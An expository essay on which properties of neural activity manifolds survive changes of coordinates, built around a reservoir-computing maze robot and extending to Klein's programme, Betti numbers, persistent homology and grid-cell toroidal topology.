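# Which properties of a neural activity manifold depend on the choice of coordinates and which do not

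## A robot in a maze whose network is said to represent left and right

A neural activity manifold is the set of states that a network of neurons, biological or artificial, visits while it performs a task. The activity of N neurons at a given moment can be written as a list of N numbers, which marks a point in the network's state space, a space with one axis per neuron. The point moves as the activity changes. It could in principle go anywhere in the space, but it often stays within a thin, curved set with far fewer dimensions. Researchers study the shape of that set to learn what the network computes, and some also claim that the network represents something by it, such as a position, a quantity, or a choice.

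Researchers choose the coordinates they use to describe a manifold. They can use the activity of each neuron, a few weighted sums of the activity of many neurons, or a curved coordinate system fitted to the data. Some properties of the manifold, such as whether it is connected, are the same under every reasonable choice, but the distance between two states is not. This difference matters when someone claims that a network represents left and right as a matter of fact, regardless of which description a researcher found convenient.

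Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2022), in *From implicit learning to explicit representations*, trained a network to steer a small simulated robot round a maze shaped like a figure 8. The robot drives along a central corridor, turns left or right at the end, and follows that side back to the start of the corridor. On each pass it has to take the side it did not take the time before. Neuroscientists give animals the same kind of task and widely assume that it needs working memory, since the corridor looks the same on every pass. A programmer would solve it with a single bit, read at the fork and flipped after each turn. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues wanted to know whether a network without such a bit could solve the task.

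### The network and its training

In a recurrent neural network, the neurons feed back into one another, so the network's activity depends on its activity a moment earlier as well as on the current input. The maze robot runs on a simple kind called an echo state network. Its builders connect the recurrent part, the "reservoir", at random and leave it fixed, training only the weights that turn the reservoir's activity into an output. *Reservoir Computing*, a 2025 survey, divides the uses of this approach into machine-learning tools and models of biological mechanisms. The maze study belongs to the second group because it presents the uncued network as a rough model of the premotor cortex.

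The reservoir has 1,400 units. Eight sensors measure the distance to the walls, and one output sets the robot's orientation. At every time step n the network goes through three calculations:

z(n) = tanh( W x(n−1) + Wᵢₙ (1; u(n)) )

x(n) = (1 − α) x(n−1) + α z(n)

o(n) = f( Wₒᵤₜ (1; z(n)) )

The state x(n) lists the 1,400 activities, and u(n) lists the eight sensor readings, preceded by a constant 1 that gives each unit a fixed input. In the first line, each unit adds its inputs from other units (weighted by W) and from the sensors (weighted by Wᵢₙ), and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The second line blends this new value into the old state. The third forms a weighted sum and applies f, a linear or piecewise linear function, to produce the steering output. The weights Wₒᵤₜ are the network's readout, through which the network itself turns its state into behaviour.

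Two settings determine how long past activity affects the network. The leak rate α is 0.0181, so at each step a unit keeps about 98% of its old activity and adds less than 2% of the new value. With the leak alone, past activity would halve in about 38 steps. The spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is 1.4, and a value above 1 allows activity to sustain itself through the recurrent connections. Slow units seem to help wherever a path crosses itself, because the right continuation depends on where the path came from. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024) describes a related task in which a network predicts the next point along a figure 8 of 200 points. A leaky echo state network can do this satisfactorily, but a classical one cannot.

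To get training data from a robot that already followed the correct route, the researchers used a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple machine that steers away from walls by changing its heading according to a weighted sum of its sensor readings. Nothing in this rule makes the vehicle alternate between left and right, so the researchers added walls at the intersections to force it along the figure 8. They then removed those walls and collected the sensor readings for the open maze. They also added noise to the positions to make the training more robust. The resulting data covered about 50,000 time steps, or 71 full circuits, which they split into a training set and a test set.

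The readout weights then come out of one formula, ridge regression:

Wₒᵤₜ = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + βI)⁻¹

Y holds the desired orientations, X holds the network's activity with one column per training step, and I is the identity matrix. The formula finds the weights that minimise the squared error plus β times the sum of the squared weights, where β is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸. The penalty on squared weights keeps them from becoming very large when many units carry nearly the same signal. Training sets only these roughly 1,400 weights and leaves some 370,000 recurrent connections at their random values, so the reservoir itself learns nothing about left or right.

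The paper describes the readout's input inconsistently. In the output equation, the readout receives the fresh values z(n), but in the training formula, X contains the blended state x(n) and the raw sensor readings. This may only be loose notation, but it leaves unclear whether the steering command passes entirely through the reservoir or comes partly from the sensors directly.

### Alternation without a cue

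The trained network drove the robot around the figure-8 maze without collisions and changed sides about every 350 steps. Over 50 simulations, the root-mean-square error averaged 0.0171 of the target's standard deviation, and R², the share of the target's variation that the output accounts for, averaged 0.9962. The robot can therefore alternate without a separate memory store. Something must still differ between a pass along the corridor that ends in a left turn and one that ends in a right turn, and Chaix-Eichel and colleagues looked for that difference in the reservoir.

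They did so with probes, which are classifiers that researchers train on a network's states but that the network itself does not use. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that keeps two classes as far apart as possible, and the other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new state the label of the stored states most like it. The researchers collected 900 data points in the central corridor, labelled each with the turn that followed, and held some back for testing. Both probes reached an accuracy of 1. When the researchers gave the same classifiers the eight sensor readings instead of the reservoir states, accuracy fell to 0.57 for the SVM and 0.43 for nearest neighbours, about the same as random guessing.

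The comparison with the sensors is the main evidence here. In a space of 1,400 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling of 900 points, so a perfect fit to the training points would mean very little, and only the points held back for testing count. The probe's failure on the sensor readings shows that the current view of the walls contains little information about left and right. The reservoir states contain a trace of the past that this view lacks. Even without a probe, we can infer that the readout responds to that trace, because the robot turns different ways at a fork where its sensor readings are much the same.

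It is harder to say what the trace represents. The researchers also ran the probes along the whole circuit and found that the predicted turn flips only a few dozen steps after the robot has made the previous one, long before it returns to the corridor. They conclude that the robot "knows quite early" where it will go next. But the turns strictly alternate, so "about to go left" and "has just gone right" describe exactly the same states, and no probe trained on this behaviour could distinguish a plan from a remnant of the last turn. Slow units with a half-life of 38 steps would also produce a delay of roughly this length as they accumulate readings from the new side of the maze. The more mundane interpretation, that the state registers which side the robot is on, fits the data equally well. The probes' predictions outside the corridor also call for caution, because the probes learned only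 from corridor states and were extrapolating everywhere else.

Chaix-Eichel and colleagues also used principal component analysis (PCA) to picture the manifold. PCA finds the direction in state space along which the states vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They applied PCA to 5,000 time steps, about seven circuits, and plotted the first two components. The plot has two symmetric halves, one for each side of the maze, separated by a straight line.

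The authors call these halves "sub-attractors". An attractor, in the usual sense, is a set of states that nearby states move towards and do not leave afterwards. The uncued network leaves each half every 350 steps or so, which means that neither half is an attractor by itself, though the whole figure may be one. It also means that the two halves join up. The state changes by small steps and passes from one half into the other and back, so the place where "left" stops and "right" begins is wherever someone draws the line. (How many loops the path contains is a separate matter, and one that topology can settle without any line.)

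### Adding a cue

For the second experiment, the researchers built another network of 1,400 units and gave it ten inputs: the eight sensors, plus one line for "left" and one for "right". Each cue line carried a 1 when the robot was due to go that way and a 0 otherwise, and both stayed at 0 outside the central corridor. The input scaling was about 10.5 for the cues and 1 for the sensors. The leak rate also rose to 0.06455, and the spectral radius to 1.505.

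The cued network drove the standard 8 more accurately than the uncued one, with an average error of 0.0050 and an R² of 0.9997 over 50 runs. By switching the cues, the researchers could also send the robot round the two sides in any order. The paper's text gives the example left, left, right, right, while the figure caption describes a randomly generated order. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues interpret this as the difference between implicit and explicit knowledge. In their account, the uncued network's dynamics contain the rule, but it can be manipulated flexibly only with the cues.

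The experiment shows that a reservoir can follow an instruction. It is weaker evidence about representation, because the experimenters supplied the two categories on two separate inputs. The paper reports no attempt to steer the uncued network by pushing its state from one half of the plot to the other, which would have tested more directly whether the difference the probes detected controls which way the robot goes.

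### What the observer contributes

The paper interprets its result more cautiously than the phrase "represents left and right" suggests. In its example, someone who can see only the part of the maze around the fork watches the robot go left, then right, then left, and infers that it is following a rule of alternation. Someone who sees the whole maze may describe the same robot as driving round one long, slightly complicated track. Both people are observers with different views of the robot, where an observer is whoever or whatever measures the network with a given choice of neurons, inputs, time window and decoder. According to the paper, the uncued network is "trapped inside an attractor" and cannot take the same side twice in a row, so describing its behaviour as a series of choices is the observer's interpretation. The paper adds that a correct prediction of behaviour can be "incidentally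 true" without explaining the mechanism.

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes the same difficulty with a different kind of recurrent agent, which learned efficient routes through grid mazes with obstacles. It cautions that even consistent, near-optimal behaviour does not establish that the network encodes "direction" or "distance".

The Bordeaux group later extended this worry to neuroscience. Splitter cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire differently at the same spot depending on where the animal has come from or is going. In *On the epistemic role of hippocampal cells*, the group ran a random reservoir on the alternation task and applied an analysis designed for real splitter cells. They found splitter cells, along with place cells, head-direction cells and decision cells, although the reservoir has no structural resemblance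 to a hippocampus. They conclude in the abstract that any model doing the same task "might" show the same cells. In the conference poster version, *Splitter cells inside a random but embodied computational model*, Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2024) wrote "will". One random network can support only the weaker claim, since the stronger one would need a proof or at least a great many different networks. Even the weaker claim is a problem for anyone who finds a left-turn cell and credits it to the circuit, because the cell may result from the shape of the route.

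Nicolas Rougier, a co-author of the maze study, then made the observer problem the subject of a doctoral project at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The project, announced in Rougier's *Embodied decision making and the emergence of concepts*, is scheduled to run from October 2025 to October 2028. A simulated agent is to learn to alternate between left and right in mazes that vary in geometry but not in topology, so corridors may stretch or bend but still connect in the same way. The network will be an echo state network small enough to analyse thoroughly from the perspectives of the sensorimotor space, the external behaviour and the neural activity. The stated goal is to use manifolds to find the conditions under which concepts such as left and right emerge, and to prove that these concepts exist independently of an external observer.

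No result on that question seems to have been published yet. The publication list on his institute's page, IMN's *Nicolas Rougier*, runs to March 2026 and includes nothing from the project, but it also omits the 2022 maze paper, so the absence is weak evidence. The closest public work is a programming contest that he opened in July 2025. Rougier's *The BrainCraft Challenge* puts a simulated robot in a maze with two loops and a central corridor and allows it 1,000 neurons under nearly the same update rule. In the first task, the robot must find out which side holds an energy source and then keep to that side. A network with handcrafted weights scored 14.71, a sparse echo state network 14.00 and a network produced by a genetic algorithm 12.70, compared with 15.00 for a human player's single reference run. The contest does not test for concepts, but it does illustrate that good performance in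 such a maze reveals little about a network's weights.

A proof of the kind Rougier wants would have to begin by sorting out which findings are facts about the network and which are facts about the observer's tools. The accuracy of 1 came from classifiers that the researchers trained on labels they had chosen. The two halves of the plot appeared along axes that PCA selected by variance, and rescaling a few hundred neurons could change the plot without losing any information. The robot, however, would turn left and right at the same moments even if no one had trained a classifier or drawn a plot.

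## Changes of coordinates and what it means for a property to survive one

A change of coordinates is an invertible rule y = h(x) that gives every state x of a network a new label y. The inverse, h⁻¹, recovers x from y, so the new labels hold exactly as much information as the old ones. In the maze robot's network, x is a list of 1,400 activities. Multiplying a few hundred of them by ten is a change of coordinates, and so is replacing each one by its cube. Leaving a unit off the list is not, because its activity generally can't be recovered from the other 1,399.

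Anyone who relabels the states also has to rewrite the rules that refer to them. If the network updates its state by x(n+1) = F(x(n), u(n)) and steers by o(n) = r(x(n)), then the same network in the new labels follows

y(n+1) = h( F( h⁻¹(y(n)), u(n) ) )

o(n) = r( h⁻¹(y(n)) )

Each formula converts y back to x and applies the old rule, and the first then converts the result to the new coordinates. The robot takes the same path through the maze, step for step.

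A toy version of the maze network with two neurons is enough to show what a change of coordinates can alter. The neurons have activities x₁ and x₂, and the output is o = x₁ − x₂. The robot turns left when o is positive and right when o is negative. The states L₁ = (0.6, 0.2) and L₂ = (0.6, −0.3) both produce left turns, and R = (0.2, 0.6) produces a right turn. L₁ is 0.50 from L₂ and 0.57 from R, so its nearest neighbour is the other left state.

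### Redescribing one network and comparing two

A researcher can freely choose the coordinate change h used to redescribe a network. This choice doesn't alter the network, so a property that changes with h is partly a property of the coordinates.

Comparing two networks also involves a map h, but here the researcher has to find it. The cued and uncued maze networks each have 1,400 units, and unit 7 in one does not correspond to unit 7 in the other. To show that the networks work alike, the researcher would need an h that carries the states of the first onto those of the second, and such a map may not exist. Invariants are most useful here for ruling one out. If one manifold has one loop and the other has two, no map that is continuous in both directions can match them, but an equal number of loops does not show that such a map exists.

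*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that differently trained networks share one underlying manifold and differ only in how they parameterise it. The maps between these parameterisations might be rotations or something much more complicated. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) treats two networks as equivalent if a transformation from a chosen group links them, and acknowledges that the choice of group reflects assumptions about which transformations preserve meaningful content. Anyone who calls a property of a single network coordinate-independent has to make the same choice, by saying which coordinates they allow.

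### From renumbered neurons to arbitrary relabelling

There are six standard classes of allowed changes, each of which contains the one before it.

The mildest changes, permutations, only renumber the neurons. Each neuron still responds to the same situations as before. With two neurons, the only way to renumber them is (x₁, x₂) → (x₂, x₁), which moves L₁ to (0.2, 0.6). That pair used to denote R, so we need to know the numbering to tell which point a pair denotes. Researchers usually assume that the numbering is arbitrary, and most measures of similarity between networks ignore it (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*).

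Rotations mix the activities of different neurons. (The class includes reflections, and therefore permutations.) Turning the toy state space by 45° gives y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so L₁ becomes (0.28, 0.57) and R becomes (−0.28, 0.57). Distances and angles stay the same, but the tuning of single neurons changes, meaning how each one's activity depends on the situation. Both original neurons responded differently to L₁ and R, but after the rotation only y₁ does. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, shift and rotate the activity of a population tuned to the orientation of an edge, and get different response patterns with the same distances between them. The number of "left-turn cells" in a population can therefore change under a rotation, which is another reason for caution about the splitter cells that the Bordeaux group found in a random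 reservoir.

Invertible linear maps, y = Ax with an invertible matrix A, can also stretch and shear. Doubling the second activity, (x₁, x₂) → (x₁, 2x₂), puts L₁ at a distance of 1.00 from L₂ and 0.89 from R. Its nearest neighbour is now R, which produces the opposite turn, so a nearest-neighbour probe that had stored L₂ and R would classify L₁ as right instead of left. Straight lines stay straight, however. The boundary x₁ = x₂ becomes y₂ = 2y₁, and any two sets of states that a flat boundary could separate before remain separable by one.

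In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a small network on images of digits, multiplied its hidden states by an invertible matrix and adjusted the output weights to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, as the algebra guarantees, but the cosine of the angle between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each state's ten nearest neighbours before and after, and found a Jaccard index (members in both sets divided by members in either) of 0.72. Cain interprets this as about 28% of neighbours changing, but two sets of ten with that index share about eight members, so the figure is nearer 16%.

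*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) reports a milder effect. It measures how far the activity of a 32-unit layer moved during training, using a distance between normalised covariance matrices. Permutations and rotations left the average path length at 2.729. Multiplying each unit by its own factor between 0.5 and 2 reduced it by about 5%, to 2.595, again without changing the outputs. A property that is not invariant can therefore still be fairly stable under the particular transformations tested.

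A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, and it can bend the space. One example is (y₁, y₂) = (x₁, x₂ + 2x₁²), whose inverse subtracts the 2x₁² term. The left states (0.5, 0.4) and (−0.5, −0.6) move to (0.5, 0.9) and (−0.5, −0.1), while the right state (0, 0.4) stays where it is. The right state is now halfway between the two left states, so no straight line can separate left from right. The steering is unchanged because the output formula becomes o = y₁ − y₂ + 2y₁², which gives each state the same output as before.

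Connectedness, loops and intrinsic dimension all survive bending by a diffeomorphism. So do the eigenvalues at a fixed point, which determine how fast small disturbances there grow or shrink. Moriel, Ricci and Nitzan (*Let's Do the Time-Warp-Attend*, 2023) used diffeomorphisms to train a classifier to distinguish systems that settle at a fixed point from those that settle into a repeating cycle. They randomly warped examples of one simple oscillator and kept the labels, because warping changes the shape of a cycle but not its existence. The classifier also worked on models of chemical reactions.

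Homeomorphisms need only be continuous in both directions, so they may have corners or infinitely steep slopes. Suppose that both toy activities halve at every step, which gives an eigenvalue of 1/2 in each direction. If we relabel the states by their cubes, (x₁, x₂) → (x₁³, x₂³), each new coordinate shrinks to an eighth at every step, so the eigenvalue in each direction becomes 1/8, although the state still decays to zero. The cube is a homeomorphism but not a diffeomorphism, because its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. *Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018) states that a homeomorphism can match two linear systems in continuous time if and only if they have equal numbers of decaying and growing directions, regardless of how fast the states decay or grow along them.

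This case arises in ordinary data analysis. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe how researchers commonly take the square root of a neuron's response to even out its noise. The square root has infinite slope at zero, so this transformation is only a homeomorphism wherever a neuron is silent.

Arbitrary bijections need not even be continuous. For activities between 0 and 1, we can interleave the decimal digits of x₁ and x₂, so that (0.600, 0.200) becomes 0.620000. With some care over expansions that end in repeating nines, this rule is invertible, even though it encodes two neurons' activities in one number. But it can give nearby states distant labels. Lowering x₁ from 0.600 to 0.599, for example, moves the label from 0.620000 to 0.529090. Arbitrary bijections preserve only whether two situations put the network in the same state, and whatever we can define from that. This includes the number of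 fixed points, which are states that the update rule leaves unchanged.

Knowing only whether two activity patterns are identical is not enough to separate the maze robot's left passes from its right ones. Its 1,400 continuous activities almost never repeat exactly, so even two passes that both end in a left turn will differ. To say that the network groups the left passes together, we need some structure that arbitrary bijections do not preserve.

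In the table, "lost" means that at least one change in the class alters the property.

| Property | Permutations | Rotations | Invertible linear maps | Diffeomorphisms | Homeomorphisms | Bijections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two-neuron example* | (x₂, x₁) | turn by 45° | (x₁, 2x₂) | (x₁, x₂ + 2x₁²) | (x₁³, x₂³) | interleaved digits |
| Tuning of single neurons | kept | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |
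| Distances and angles | kept | kept | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Linear separability, embedding dimension | kept | kept | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| Eigenvalues at fixed points | kept | kept | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| Connectedness, loops, intrinsic dimension, stability of fixed points | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| Which situations share a state, number of fixed points | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |

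Whether a particular network is really indifferent to all these changes is a separate question, since its tanh acts on each neuron individually.

### Klein's programme

Geometry had split into several theories that were developing almost independently when the mathematician Felix Klein proposed a similar way to classify them in *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry* (Klein, 1872). In his scheme, each geometry has a space and a group of transformations, meaning a collection that contains the combination of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The geometry is the study of whatever those transformations leave unchanged. School geometry allows movements, reflections and changes of overall size, so a triangle's angles are geometric properties but its position on the page is not. Topology, which Klein knew as *analysis situs*, allows continuous distortion. Richard Courant,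 quoted in *Klein vs Mehrtens* (2018), later compared the role of Klein's programme in geometry to that of the periodic system in chemistry.

Klein called the choice of group "quite arbitrary" and considered the resulting geometries equally valid. So describing a property as "coordinate-independent" is incomplete until we specify which changes of coordinates we allow. For example, the distance between L₁ and R is coordinate-independent if we allow only rotations, but not if we also allow stretching.

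He also explained that the properties a larger group does not preserve become relations between the figure and something added to it. Under linear maps, the distance from L₁ to R is no longer a property of the two states alone, but it is still a relation between those states and a particular ruler, the one on which a unit of activity in either neuron has the same length. We then have to ask whether anything about the network justifies adding that ruler.

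A theorem in Klein's text helps explain the middle of the table. Every point-transformation acts like a linear map on an infinitesimally small region, provided, in modern terms, that it is smooth. The eigenvalues at a fixed point depend only on its immediate surroundings, so bending the rest of the space does not affect them.

Researchers who compare neural networks have disagreed about which group of transformations a similarity measure should ignore. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues wanted measures to ignore all invertible linear maps, because the next linear layer could undo any of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for ignoring only rotations and uniform rescaling. Since it also centres the data beforehand, translations are ignored too, which gives the similarity transformations of school geometry. One reason it gives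 is that training is not invariant to invertible linear maps. Another is that with more neurons than data points, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps treats all full-rank representations as equivalent.

The maze study's corridor data would have this problem, because it has 900 states and 1,400 units. If the states are linearly independent, some invertible matrix maps them onto 900 points of random noise, and a similarity score that ignores linear maps could not distinguish the two sets. This is a good reason not to use such a score on a small sample, but it doesn't affect whether a linear map is a legitimate way to redescribe one network.

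### Invariant and covariant

Some quantities change with the coordinates by a fixed rule, so that what we compute from them stays the same. The toy network's readout is the vector w = (1, −1), and its output is o = wᵀx. If y = Ax, then x = A⁻¹y, and therefore

o = wᵀA⁻¹y = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀy

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The new readout vector is w′ = A⁻ᵀw. When we double the second activity, w′ is (1, −0.5), and L₁ becomes (0.6, 0.4). The output is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, just as it was before. We say that the output is invariant and the readout vector is covariant. Cain and Krishnagopal both used this rule to adjust their output weights.

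A small step v from one state to another follows a different rule and becomes Av. (Tensor calculus calls only one of these rules "covariant" and the other "contravariant", but here "covariant" covers both.) Confusing the two rules leads to mistakes. Suppose a researcher tries to push the state "in the direction of the readout" by adding a small multiple of w to x. In the doubled coordinates, the same recipe adds a multiple of (1, −0.5) to y. In the original coordinates, that is a step along (1, −0.25) instead of (1, −1), so it pushes the network to a different state.

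Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, has the same mismatch, because it adds a list of derivatives, which changes like w, to a list of weights as if the derivatives were a step. Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, gives the example of switching a network's units from the sigmoid function to tanh. If the weights are divided by four and the biases shifted to match, the network still computes the same function, but the gradient points in a different direction and training takes a different course. Turning derivatives into a direction requires choosing a scalar product, which is a ruler in Klein's sense.

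Distances can be covariant too, if we transform the distance formula along with the states. In the doubled coordinates, the formula √(Δy₁² + Δy₂²/4) gives 0.57 for the distance from L₁ to R, as before. The distance then doesn't depend on the coordinates, but this does not justify our original choice of formula.

### Two meanings of "observer-dependent"

A finding may depend on the observer because it changes when the observer relabels the measured states, as the nearest neighbour of L₁ does. An invariant finding doesn't change under relabelling, but it may still depend on the observer because it would change if they measured something else, such as other neurons or a different stretch of time.

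Kriegeskorte and Wei give an example with two neurons that respond to the orientation of an edge. If their tuning curves are sine waves 90° apart, the joint activity traces a circle as the edge turns. As the offset grows, the circle flattens into an ellipse, which is an invertible linear image of the circle. At 180° the ellipse would collapse onto a line segment, where pairs of orientations share a state, and no change of coordinates could separate them. With other tuning curves the path may cross itself, so two orientations share a state at the crossing. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that adding a third neuron can give these two orientations different states.

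Where the maze robot's sensor readings are the same before a left turn as before a right turn, relabelling them would not help tell the turns apart either. The choice of what to measure can affect even the properties near the bottom of the table. Suppose the activity of two neurons traces a path that crosses itself once, like a figure 8, and the activity of a third neuron separates the strands at the crossing. An observer who records only the first two neurons will count two loops, while an observer who records all three will count one. Each count will survive every smooth relabelling of what that observer recorded.

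## Connectedness, loops and holes

Loop counts belong to a family of invariants called Betti numbers. The first, b0, is the number of connected pieces, where two states belong to the same piece if a continuous path within the set joins them. The second, b1, is the number of independent loops. A closed curve counts as a loop only if it is not the edge of any surface within the set. The third, b2, is the number of cavities, which are closed surfaces that the set does not fill in.

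A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), because part of the disc fills in any closed curve drawn on it. A circle has (1, 1, 0) and a hollow sphere (1, 0, 1). A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has (1, 2, 1). One loop runs round the hole, another runs round the tube, and the surface encloses the space inside the tube. Curves that wind round both ways are combinations of those two loops, so they do not add to the count.

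Every homeomorphism preserves these numbers. Suppose h is a homeomorphism from a manifold M to a manifold M′. It maps any path between two states in M to a path between their images in M′, and h⁻¹ maps any path in M′ back to one in M, so the two manifolds have equally many pieces. If a closed curve in M is the edge of a surface in M, h maps that surface to one in M′ whose edge is the image of the curve. h⁻¹ does likewise for surfaces in M′, so a loop that is not the edge of any surface in one manifold corresponds to a loop that is not the edge of any surface in the other. The same argument works for cavities, with closed surfaces in place of curves and solid regions in place of surfaces.

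The argument requires the map and its inverse to be continuous. For example, a map can wrap a line segment that includes its first point but not its last once round a circle. This map is continuous and invertible, yet it creates a loop. Its inverse is not continuous, because it cuts the circle open and sends close neighbours to opposite ends of the segment.

A ring and a band both have Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), meaning one connected piece, one loop and no enclosed cavity, but they are not homeomorphic because the ring is a curve and the band is a surface.

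### One loop in the maze

Chaix-Eichel and colleagues did not count the loops in their maze network's activity, so what follows is a derivation and not one of their measurements. The robot's path on the floor is a graph with two junctions, one at each end of the central corridor, and three edges: the corridor, the left side and the right side. For a connected graph,

b1 = edges − junctions + 1

because joining V junctions without closing a loop takes V − 1 edges, and every further edge closes one loop. The floor path therefore has b1 = 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

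Assume that the robot repeats its route exactly, so the network's activity returns to its starting state after a full circuit of about 700 steps. The steps are small enough to treat the trajectory as a continuous curve. If the network is never in the same state at two different moments of the circuit, this curve closes without crossing itself, and b1 = 1. If the network instead went through the same states on both passes along the corridor, those two parts of the curve would coincide, and the trajectory would have the shape of the floor path, with b1 = 2.

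The probe results support a single loop, since the probes predicted the next turn perfectly from the network's state and hardly at all from the sensors. There is also a logical reason to expect one. Without noise, a robot in the same place, facing the same way and with the same network state, must go on to do the same thing. The robot turns left after one pass and right after the next, so its position, heading or network state must differ all the way along the corridor. The difference could in principle be a slight change in the robot's path, but then the probes should have been able to predict the turn from the sensors. The simulation adds a little noise to the reservoir, so the real trajectory is closer to a thin tube than a curve, but a tube still has b1 = 1 if its strands do not touch.

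The count therefore drops from 2 on the floor to 1 in the network. The two sets are not homeomorphic, so no choice of coordinates can turn the network's states into a copy of the robot's position. The network is in different states on two passes through the same position, which is a form of memory.

The number of loops alone does not quite establish this. A network that encoded only how far the robot had travelled since the last fork would also have a single loop, but its activity would go round that loop twice per circuit instead of once. The number of laps, like the number of loops, does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so we can use both.

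The trajectory is one connected loop (b0 = 1), not separate "left" and "right" objects. Cutting it at two points gives two arcs, but a homeomorphism can slide those cuts to any other two points, so topology does not determine where left ends. A network that can also repeat a side, as the cued one can, should have at least two loops, one for each repeated lap. These loops would still be connected by the states the network passes through when it switches sides.

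### Growing balls around recorded states

Counting loops is harder with real data because a recording is a finite set of points, which strictly speaking has as many pieces as points and no loops. Chung and Abbott (2021) point out in *Neural population geometry* that, because of noise and sparse sampling, neural "manifolds" are often not manifolds in the mathematical sense.

Persistent homology gets round this by thickening the points. It places a ball around each one, lets all the balls grow together, and keeps track of the holes in their union. Software usually works with an approximation, the Vietoris-Rips complex, which it builds as follows:

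1. Choose a distance α and join every pair of points no further apart than α.
2. Fill in every triangle whose three sides are present, and every tetrahedron whose six edges are present.
3. Count the pieces, loops and cavities.
4. Increase α and repeat, noting the value at which each feature appears (its birth) and the value at which it disappears (its death).

Each feature becomes a bar running from its birth to its death, and the full set of bars is the barcode. Researchers usually treat long bars as real structure and short ones as sampling noise.

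Suppose 12 states are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, in the plane of two neurons' activities. Neighbouring states connect at α = 0.52 and form a ring. The ring lasts until α = 1.73, when the triangles become large enough to cover the centre. The barcode shows one loop, as a bar of length 1.21.

Multiplying the second neuron's activity by 0.2 is an invertible linear map, so the circle becomes a flat ellipse and its loop remains. Among the 12 recorded points, however, the two sides of the ellipse are at most 0.40 apart, while some neighbours along the curve are 0.50 apart, so the sides join before the ring has closed. The barcode now has four short bars for loops, none longer than 0.13, and a researcher looking for a long bar would conclude that there is no loop. With 120 recorded states instead of 12, the loop would appear again as a bar from about 0.05 to about 0.4.

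So b1 is an invariant, but the usual estimate of it depends on the distances between states, the scale at which we look and how densely we sample.

In the maze, the estimate could even hide the memory. Suppose the two strands through the corridor are a small, roughly constant distance apart. While α is below that distance, the method finds one loop. Once α exceeds it, the strands merge and the method finds two loops, as on the floor, until the sides fill in as well. The barcode then has two long bars, and simply counting them gives b1 = 2. The late start of the second bar is the sign of memory. Scaling up the activity of the units that differ most between the two passes would delay that bar further, but would add no information.

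In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2025) lists outliers, undersampling and strongly nonlinear maps among the known problems for persistent homology. He also notes that the barcode reflects geometric features such as curvature and convexity, which is a drawback when the question is purely topological.

### A ring for direction and a torus for position

Head-direction cells fire when an animal faces a particular way. Chung and Abbott describe how persistent homology helped reveal a ring in the joint activity of these cells in mammals. In mice foraging in an open space, the activity of such cells in the thalamus shows one long-lived loop and no sign of a torus, and the state's position on the ring closely follows the measured head angle. The ring remains during REM sleep, when the head isn't turning, so the circuit does not merely copy its current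 input.

In non-REM sleep the long loop disappears from the barcode. The overall level of activity rises and falls, and states of low activity fill in the middle of the ring to form a cone. Most of the information about direction remains, because the angle around the cone still gives a direction except near the tip, where activity is very weak.

Each grid cell fires at many places in an environment, and these places form a hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same module have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but the patterns are offset from one another. The module returns to roughly the same state when the animal moves one full spacing along either of two independent directions. The states should therefore form a torus, the surface made by gluing together the opposite edges of a rhombus.

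Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this in three rats, using probes that recorded hundreds of cells at once. They found six modules and analysed between 65 and 149 grid cells in each, leaving out cells that also responded to head direction. While the rats foraged in an open box, all six modules showed four long bars, representing one connected piece, two loops and one cavity. To see what chance would produce, they shifted each cell's spikes in time by a random amount and recomputed the barcode 1,000 times. The shifts destroy the coordination between cells. The four real bars were longer than any from the shuffled data. The pattern also appeared when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track.

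The results from sleep were more mixed, with a torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep. One module, with only 72 cells, showed no torus in either. In another, the 111 cells together showed no torus in slow-wave sleep, but the 69 that fired in bursts did, so the result depended on which neurons were analysed.

Gardner and colleagues also chose to keep the 15,000 moments with the most activity, reduce the data to six principal components, thin the moments to 1,200 points and derive the distances from the angles between states. They report that they needed to reduce the number of dimensions to demonstrate the torus firmly. The shuffled data went through the same steps, so those steps do not produce a torus from uncoordinated cells. But the shuffles do not show that another reasonable distance would give the same barcode, and Gardner and colleagues call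 their significance criterion a heuristic.

Even a perfect count of (1, 2, 1) would not prove that the states form a torus, because a hollow sphere with two loops of wire attached has the same Betti numbers. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* explains that homology does determine the topology of a set that is locally two-dimensional and orientable and has no boundary or singular points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledged that other spaces have similar barcodes, and obtained better evidence for a torus than the four bars alone by assigning each state an angle along each of the two loops. The vast majority of cells fired at a single place on the resulting torus. Their preferred places moved by only 31.5° on average between the box and the track, compared with 135.8° in shuffled data.

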